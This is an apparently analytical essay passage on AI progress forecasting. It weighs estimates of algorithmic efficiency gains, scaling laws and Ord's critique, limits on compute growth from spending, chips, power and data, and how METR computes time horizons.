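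The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the estimated growth rate substantially in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as 9 times slower. The article, written by someone who worked on the original estimate, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

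Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute as

score = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from additional compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family shared algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so developers could reach the same score with e^1.77, or about 6, times less compute after a year.

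Small changes in k have a large effect on this result. The factor is about 4 with the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20, and about 20 with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. A smaller k means that additional compute improves models less, so better algorithms must account for more of the progress. Across the three families, the estimates ranged from 1 (no algorithmic progress) to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the successive records for the least training compute any developer had used to reach that level. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement falls about 60-fold. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall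 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

These figures measure *catch-up* progress, meaning how much less compute developers need to match what someone has already achieved. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and their total doesn't include the compute that produced the stronger model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it copied with about 3% of the training compute. A developer trying to build a model more capable than any in existence has no stronger model to copy, so adding 16- or 60-fold gains to a forecast of the most capable models would be a mistake. One commenter on the full post thought the figures were too high even for catch-up progress.

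| Estimate | Factor per year | OOMs over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's assumption | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3 (1.8 to 5.3) | 1.9 (1.0 to 2.9) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 3.1 (0 to 6.8) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 4.0 (1.2 to 6.8) |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 16 to 60 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the gain over four years is 81-fold, while at 60 times a year it is 13 million-fold. Part of the spread in estimates comes from the performance level researchers choose as the target. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 an image classifier needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. They warned that similar comparisons sometimes give an astronomical number without much meaning.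 Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the measured gain depends on how hard the target is. If an old design can reach it with a little more compute, new algorithms seem to have saved little, but if no realistic amount of compute would be enough, they seem to account for nearly all the progress. Some published trend lines based on a handful of models imply gains of 30,000-fold a year.

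### Do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

Effective compute is a single number only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a figure that assumes the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8 months.

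Researchers trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the improvements would reduce compute by a factor of 21.7, but together they reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 because some overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, the total for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

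The exception was the change in basic design from the LSTM, the usual type of network for language models before 2017, to the transformer, which underlies nearly all current ones. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time, while a transformer processes many pieces in parallel. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three gives about 3,400, which is much closer to 22,000.

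Suppose, for example, that an old algorithm's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, and a new one's is proportional to C^(−0.06). If the two have the same error at C = 1, the old algorithm needs C^1.2 compute to match the new one at compute C, so the new algorithm is C^0.2 times as efficient. When developers increase compute 100,000-fold, the new algorithm's measured advantage grows tenfold, even though neither algorithm has changed.

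Adding half an OOM for compute and half for algorithms would then partly count the same cause twice. If compute stopped growing, much of the algorithmic progress would stop too. The measured rate of algorithmic progress would also depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at about double, so the measured growth is zero.

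Cunningham and colleagues write that this work shows "conclusively" that the usual formula, capability = A × T, is wrong, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. They offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, developers need more compute to benefit from further improvements. This would limit the research loop, because even if AI invented excellent algorithms overnight, developers would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less restrictive explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were working at ever larger scales, and they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

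"Conclusively" seems too strong. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 352-fold gain comes from extrapolating the results to 10²², about five OOMs beyond anything the researchers tested. Few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so the researchers may have underestimated them. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let the benefits of scale change over time, their formulas fitted about as well as the one with constant benefits, so the historical record doesn't show whether those benefits changed. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain, and thinks better data is responsible for most of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, are fairly similar in design, yet a gain of 10-fold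 a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient.

### Unhobbling and the limits of rough accounting

Unhobbling is even harder to count. Aschenbrenner cites a result in which people preferred a small model trained on human ratings to a model more than 100 times larger without that training. He estimates that step-by-step reasoning is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems. On METR's agentic tasks, better training, tools and supporting software raised the same GPT-4 base model's score from 5% to nearly 40%.

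Each of these multipliers applies only to the task it was measured on. Training on human ratings may be worth 2 OOMs for pleasing readers and nothing for solving equations. No amount of training compute lets a model without internet access find out today's weather, so the gain from a browser on that task has no finite equivalent in OOMs. Aschenbrenner admitted that such gains are hard to put on the scale of effective compute and left them off his main chart, though he guessed that they were about as large as the gains from compute or algorithms. His three categories also lack fixed boundaries. MIRI's figures include reasoning training, which he would count as unhobbling, so a forecaster who added an allowance for unhobbling to those figures would count reasoning training twice.

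Critics of the charts object that "OOM" sometimes refers to operations, sometimes to savings from better algorithms, and sometimes to an overall sense of how capable a model is. Only the operations can be counted. The school labels are another problem, because a preschooler can learn almost anything given time, while GPT-2 could not decide what it needed to learn and then learn it. The idea of hobbling also makes the labels hard to test. If GPT-4 fails at something high school students do easily, one can always reply that it has the raw intelligence but is hobbled.

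The best defence of counting orders of magnitude (OOMs) is that a rough total doesn't require precise numbers. If Aschenbrenner was wrong about compute by a factor of three, his total of 5 OOMs changes by only about half an OOM. Listing the components separately also lets a critic correct one and keep the others. His first two components, compute and algorithmic efficiency, can both be defined in terms of operations, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations developers need.

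This defence works well for physical compute but less well for algorithms, where the estimates for four years run from 0 to 6.8 OOMs, a wider range than his whole forecast. It doesn't help with the school labels, because even an exact count of effective compute would not show what a model with 5 more OOMs can do.

### What does ten times more compute buy?

Scaling laws are more exact but narrower, because they predict a language model's *loss*. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%.

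In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

loss = constant × C^(−0.05)

Multiplying the compute C by 10 multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A 100-fold increase lowers the loss by 21%, and the 100,000-fold increase that Aschenbrenner expected over four years would lower it by 44%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

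Later work changed both the recipe and the formula. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.4 times larger and used 1.9 times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their law, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it, is

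loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow. E does not, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would sometimes be surprised.

When developers balance N and D optimally, the avoidable loss, which is the part above E, falls as a power of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent was 0.154, and Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 on different text. Ten times the compute therefore removes 30% of the avoidable loss with the first exponent and 19% with the second. These percentages are larger than 11%, but they apply to a smaller quantity. Gundlach and colleagues put E at 1.9 for their text, so a model with a loss of 2.5 has an avoidable loss of 0.6. With their exponent, ten times the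 compute would lower the total loss to about 2.38, or by 5%. No amount of compute could halve the total loss, because 1.25 is below E.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), argues that the scaling laws which inspired the AI boom actually describe terrible returns. If one defines accuracy as the inverse of loss, the 2020 law implies that

compute = constant × accuracy²⁰

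Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had halved the error by using a million times as much compute, and that halving it again would take another millionfold increase. At that rate, the compute needed grows with about the 20th power of the factor by which the error shrinks, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem with that kind of growth tractable. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most other fields, Ord writes, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources and would consider it a bad sign if every further improvement needed another such increase.

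Ord thinks Chinchilla made matters worse, if anything, because its curve of loss against compute flattens even on a log-log chart. But any curve that approaches a minimum above zero flattens on such a chart. The bend partly reflects how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable, and subtracting the minimum makes the line roughly straight again.

Ord also writes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each improvement without changing how quickly that requirement grows. The results on LSTMs suggest otherwise, since the transformer's advantage over them grew with scale. If those results hold, they weaken both Aschenbrenner's addition of separate trends and Ord's claim that algorithms can't improve the returns to compute.

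The main reply to Ord is that loss is a poor measure of usefulness. By the 2020 law, the extra physical compute in GPT-4 would have lowered GPT-2's loss by only about 35%. But GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4 did better than most high school students on many college entrance and placement exams. A small gain in reliability can make a model much more capable at tasks with many steps. If a model makes an unrecoverable mistake on 2% of steps, it completes a 100-step task 13% of the time, and halving that error rate to 1% raises its success rate to 37%.

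Ord accepts much of this. He writes that real-world value may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and that a company could rationally spend enormous sums if the result might replace a large share of human labour. His paradox is a good argument against treating the smoothness of scaling laws as a sign of efficiency, but it doesn't show that more compute is a bad investment.

But the reply doesn't give Aschenbrenner a reliable way to convert OOMs into abilities either. He notes that OpenAI found a smooth trend in GPT-4's coding performance over 6 OOMs of compute, and says that finding such trends is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". No true scale of capability exists to determine which graph is right. If analysts can choose the measure and the axes after seeing the data, they will often find a straight line, and it may not continue.

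### Straight lines and rising costs

The same kind of chart can make diminishing returns look like steady progress. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition for high school students. One showed accuracy against compute used in training, the other against compute used while answering. Both lines were roughly straight, and both had a logarithmic axis for compute. Such a line has the equation

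score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Every additional b points require ten times the compute. If b is 10 and the latest run cost $10 million, then at the same prices the next three gains of 10 points would take runs costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. On an ordinary compute axis, the line would curve, rising steeply and then becoming almost flat. Ord calls charts of this kind potentially "highly misleading". A straight line against a logarithmic horizontal axis means that each equal gain takes more compute than the last, whereas a straight line against time on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis means that a quantity is growing faster and faster.

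In December 2024, the preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88% when OpenAI gave it 172 times as much compute to answer with. With the extra compute, it produced tens of millions of tokens per puzzle. Ord estimated that a person hired online would solve such a puzzle for less than $5.

Much of the recent progress has come from letting models think longer before answering and from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In his 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord read OpenAI's charts as showing that 100 times more compute for answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same improvement through reinforcement learning took roughly 10,000 times more. Reinforcement learning started as a very small share of training compute, so companies could afford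 several large increases at first, but each further one would add much more to the total. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model.

Training compute is therefore no longer a full measure of what determines a model's capability. Three months before o1's release, Aschenbrenner predicted that models able to think for millions of tokens instead of hundreds would use 4 OOMs more compute when answering. He suggested that this might be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute, based on a study of the board game Hex in which 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking made up for 1 OOM of training. Nobody knew whether that ratio would hold for office work.

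Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, even though at any one time each further improvement costs more than the last. Aschenbrenner estimated that the price of answering half the questions correctly on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, fell by a factor of nearly 1,000 in under two years. Users who are satisfied with today's performance save money as a result, but a company that wants to keep improving its best model has to spend the savings, and usually more, on the next improvement.

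If compute grows by a constant factor each year and a score rises by a constant amount for every tenfold increase in compute, the score rises linearly over time. At 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and 10 points per OOM, it gains 7 points a year. That steady gain depends on compute growing 5-fold every year. If compute growth slowed to 2-fold a year and algorithms contributed nothing more, the gain would fall to 3 points a year.

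## Can compute keep growing at its recent rate?

Compute in the largest training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months almost as soon as OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) reported that trend. It had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, or about tenfold a year, partly because chips improved but mostly because researchers found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to end the trend eventually. But they wrote that "absolute limits remain far away", because the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. They thought the trend could last several more years, though they warned that past data could not show how long.

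Growth at that rate would soon reach those limits. At constant prices, a $5 million purchase that grows tenfold a year reaches $1 trillion in 5.3 years. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments on this trend would quickly become unaffordable, and that it could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the figures first looked like a sign that powerful AI was near, but then led Carey and others to the opposite view. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, also saw the figures as a possible reason to expect slower progress. If the achievements of those years had taken a 300,000-fold increase in compute, progress would slow once compute could no longer grow so fast.

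In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated the cost of continued growth in training compute. If compute for the largest training run kept doubling every 3.4 months and the price of compute stayed constant, that run would cost more than the yearly output of the US economy by about 2026.

By then the trend had already ended, as Lyzhov had reported in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, and growth had resumed at a slower but still rapid pace. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was growing 4- to 5-fold a year.

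The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used in 2017, which works out to a doubling every eight months. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 100-million-fold. Carey was right that the faster pace could not last, but a shortage of money doesn't explain why it ended when it did. The largest runs at that time cost only millions of dollars, and companies have since spent far more.

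### What makes training compute grow

The compute in a training run depends on how much hardware a developer buys, how fast that hardware is for its price, and how long it runs:

training compute = hardware spending × speed per dollar × length of run

Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing speed each year and runs stay the same length. For compute to grow 5-fold a year, spending must grow by a factor of 5/1.4, or about 3.6, each year. Over four years, spending would grow about 160-fold, raising the hardware bill for one run from $500 million to about $80 billion. If a dollar buys only 1.3 times as much each year, which is roughly the historical rate for AI chips, the four-year increase is about 220-fold.

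Longer training runs have made this easier, because they tie up the chips for longer but don't require a bigger cluster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs, and reports that runs have been lengthening by about 1.4 times a year. (On a logarithmic scale, they account for closer to a fifth of the growth.) If runs keep lengthening at that rate, hardware spending has to rise only 2.6-fold a year, or 42-fold in four years.

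Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. Developers have little reason to train for much more than a year, because algorithms and chips improve in the meantime, and a competitor who starts later could finish with a better model. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an August 2024 study by Epoch AI, gives a speculated length of about 100 days for GPT-4's training. If runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year from there, they will last a full year in less than four years. Once runs stop getting longer, developers who want to keep compute growing 5-fold a year will have to raise hardware spending 3.6-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold.

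### Who pays?

AI companies' total spending on compute is growing at about these rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. These totals include the cost of serving users as well as training.

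Revenue has grown quickly too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

The companies also rely on borrowed money. Anthropic announced $50 billion of new infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was still below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for computing systems that Anthropic will lease and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when Anthropic uses more of these systems, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses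 on $30 billion of the computing debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Most of the debt that Broadcom supports carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without its support.

The Epoch AI analysis concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The evidence is good for a project of this size but weak for the larger projects that would follow if spending kept growing 3.6-fold a year. Four years later, an equivalent project would cost about $8 trillion, and suppliers could hardly guarantee debts of that size.

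The large cloud companies that own much of the hardware already spend most of what they earn. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, part of which goes to power contracts, leases and maintenance. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected over $1 trillion for 2027. A June analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Any spending above that cash flow has to come from savings, borrowing or investors.

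Anthropic and OpenAI can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% of the total and increase their compute 4-fold a year, while the world total grows 3-fold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can't keep growing 4-fold a year unless the world total does too, which would require capital spending to more than double every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, or nearly 1% of gross world product, three doublings would take that spending to about 8%. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

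Growth may slow before then because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors who face costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will proceed in steps, building and selling products and seeing what they earn before deciding on the next investment. Each larger project also takes longer to complete. At 5-fold a year, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. If each further tenfold increase took six months longer than the last, yearly growth would fall to 3.3-fold during the next tenfold increase and 2.6-fold during the one after.

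### Chips, memory and electric power

Even with enough money, companies can only buy the chips that manufacturers produce. To make an AI chip, a specialised factory has to join a processor and stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, in a single package. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, not processors. This shortage should be easier to relieve than a shortage of processors. The Epoch AI study from 2024 estimated that the 2 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time) expected that year would use only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors.

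The computing power of newly sold chips grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. That is also slower than the 5-fold a year growth in training compute, but developers can train one model at several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

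The 2024 study projected that electric power would become the first physical limit. It examined a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 5,000 times that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Meta trained Llama on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The study projected that by 2030 chips would be 4 times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic would double that efficiency, and runs would last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take 27 × 5,000/24 megawatts, or a little under 6 gigawatts.

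Pilz and colleagues reached a higher figure in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by extending trends in the largest computing clusters. On those trends, the leading cluster in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so it has plenty of electricity in total, but delivering several gigawatts to one place is difficult. The data centre at New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. According to the 2024 study, single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030, and one developer might get 2 to 45 gigawatts by connecting sites across the country.

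So far, construction has kept up. The earlier forecast *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that construction times and regulation of land and energy production would slow the growth in chips. But the data centre power available to OpenAI rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. Even if OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts, it won't be able to use all of it for one model. Epoch AI estimates that AI power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and *inference* (running finished models for users), which would leave about 4 gigawatts for training.

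### Data and the speed of training

Larger models need more training text. The largest training sets known in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 500 trillion, more than 30 times as many. Under the Chinchilla law, model size and data should grow in proportion, so 30 times the data allows a model 30 times as large and a training run with 900 times the compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year, training runs would reach that limit in a little over four years. The study estimated that images and video could roughly triple the supply of data.

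Models can also generate their own training data. This works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with code that has to pass a test. A developer can generate many answers and train only on the correct ones. The study estimated that generating enough good data for a run might take about as much compute as the run itself, which would double the total. It also warned that models trained too heavily on generated data may stop improving or get worse.

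The last physical limit is the time each training step takes. A model processes a batch of data and adjusts its parameters before starting the next, so adding chips can't make the batches run simultaneously. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them further makes little difference. Each step also takes longer as models grow, and eventually a run can't finish within a reasonable time.

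| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time per training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

From these ranges, the study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible by 2030. It assumed that a developer could use up to about 80% of its compute for the run. If only a third is available, as the later estimate of power use suggests, the largest feasible run is smaller by a factor of 2.4. With compute growing 5-fold a year, reaching the original size would take six to seven months longer.

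This conclusion is weaker support for continued 5-fold growth than it appears, because the run could happen on schedule even if growth slowed considerably. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 400 times larger than Grok 4's. From mid-2025, growth of 5-fold a year would reach that size in early 2029, but growth of only 3-fold a year would still reach it by the end of 2030.

The study also left open whether anyone would want to pay for such a run. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again judged that growth could continue to the end of the decade. The most credible reasons it gave for a departure from the trend were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. Epoch AI's article on lead times is compatible with this, since growth can slow because investors wait, even when faster growth is physically possible.

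### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's initial training would have taken about 10²⁷ operations if the model had been as large a step up in compute as earlier GPT models.

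OpenAI had concentrated on *post-training* a smaller model. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, is all the training that follows *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Competition may have contributed. Josh You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that OpenAI considered this a disaster.

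Total training compute can fall while a developer expands the method that is working best. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pre-training a large model and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. For its next model, it spends 30 units on each. Reinforcement learning compute has grown 30-fold, but total training compute has fallen from 101 units to 60. The company can't repeat this for long, because another 30-fold increase in reinforcement learning would take 900 units, and total training compute would rise steeply. This is a good reason to expect GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, as Epoch AI predicted.

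A trend line through training runs also leaves out most of what AI companies do with their chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or inference. OpenAI's total compute then grew about 4-fold in 2025, even though GPT-5 interrupted the pattern of ever larger training runs that year. Anyone looking only at training runs could have wrongly concluded that compute had stopped growing. It would also be a mistake to assume that a company's training runs are growing quickly because its total compute is. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens from AI models is growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to supply them only 3- to 4-fold, so companies may have to choose between serving customers and training larger models.

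The trend line is also becoming harder to update. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders can still follow chip sales, spending and the size of data centres, but these don't show how much compute went into any particular model.

### What would a slowdown do to capabilities?

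Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last. Efficiency can then keep growing at a steady rate only if E keeps growing, and over time its growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments grow together, the result is

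growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. With the values γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95 that the paper gives, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. These are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so half of 4-fold a year is 2-fold. If compute growth slowed by that much, a 207-day doubling time for the horizon would become 414 days.

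The formula requires γ to stay constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the models' time horizons from other benchmarks. On a log-log plot, the horizon rose in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the top. The fit improved when they accounted for how each model split its compute between size and data. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families.

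Their forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows. If γ falls as models grow, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay for a one-week horizon increases from two years to seven.

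These delays depend on the assumption that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a future in which AI does the research and keeps improving algorithms without more chips. Accounting for human researchers changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues included them in a rough calculation, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. A more serious problem is that the horizon may have started growing faster in 2024, while Epoch AI's estimates of growth in training compute stayed at 4- to 5-fold a year. If so, reinforcement learning or something else besides total compute was also driving the horizon, and the link between compute and the horizon is weaker than the formula implies.

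Toby Ord also expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, largely because he thinks further gains from reinforcement learning will be very expensive. Some readers of his essays disagree. One did not think the returns to pre-training had become much worse. Another quoted an estimate, made before GPT-5's release, that frontier training compute was still growing 12-fold every two years, or about 3.5-fold a year.

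*Slowdown After 2028* argues that after 2027 to 2029 training compute will grow 3 to 4 times more slowly than now, so that repeating about six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If compute now grows 5-fold a year, it would then grow 1.5- to 1.7-fold, only a little faster than better chips would allow at constant spending. The essay also predicts that natural text will run out at around the same time, and suggests that training for reasoning mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pre-training. If reasoning training can create new abilities, the slowdown in compute would matter less. The slowdown would probably also be gradual, because each year's purchases add to the hardware a company already owns, so its total compute can keep growing for years after its spending levels off.

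## Is measured capability itself growing exponentially?

Forecasting what AI will be able to do requires a trend in ability as well as one in compute. Most forecasters use METR's time horizon, because ordinary test scores don't give a long enough series. Models soon answer nearly every question on a test correctly, and their scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and put them on one scale by measuring how long each task takes a person.

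### How METR calculates a time horizon

In the first half of 2026, METR used a set of 228 software tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as completing a word of code. Most of the others take between a minute and several hours, and a few are research problems that take many hours, such as turning GPT-2 into a chatbot. METR recruits software engineers to attempt the tasks and times them, usually about four attempts per task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without a valid timing, it used an expert's estimate.

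Each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The plot of p against the logarithm of t is a logistic curve that falls from 1 toward 0. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

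The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. At 80% it is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

When β is 0.6, this is about a tenth of h. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly fits this case, with a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%.

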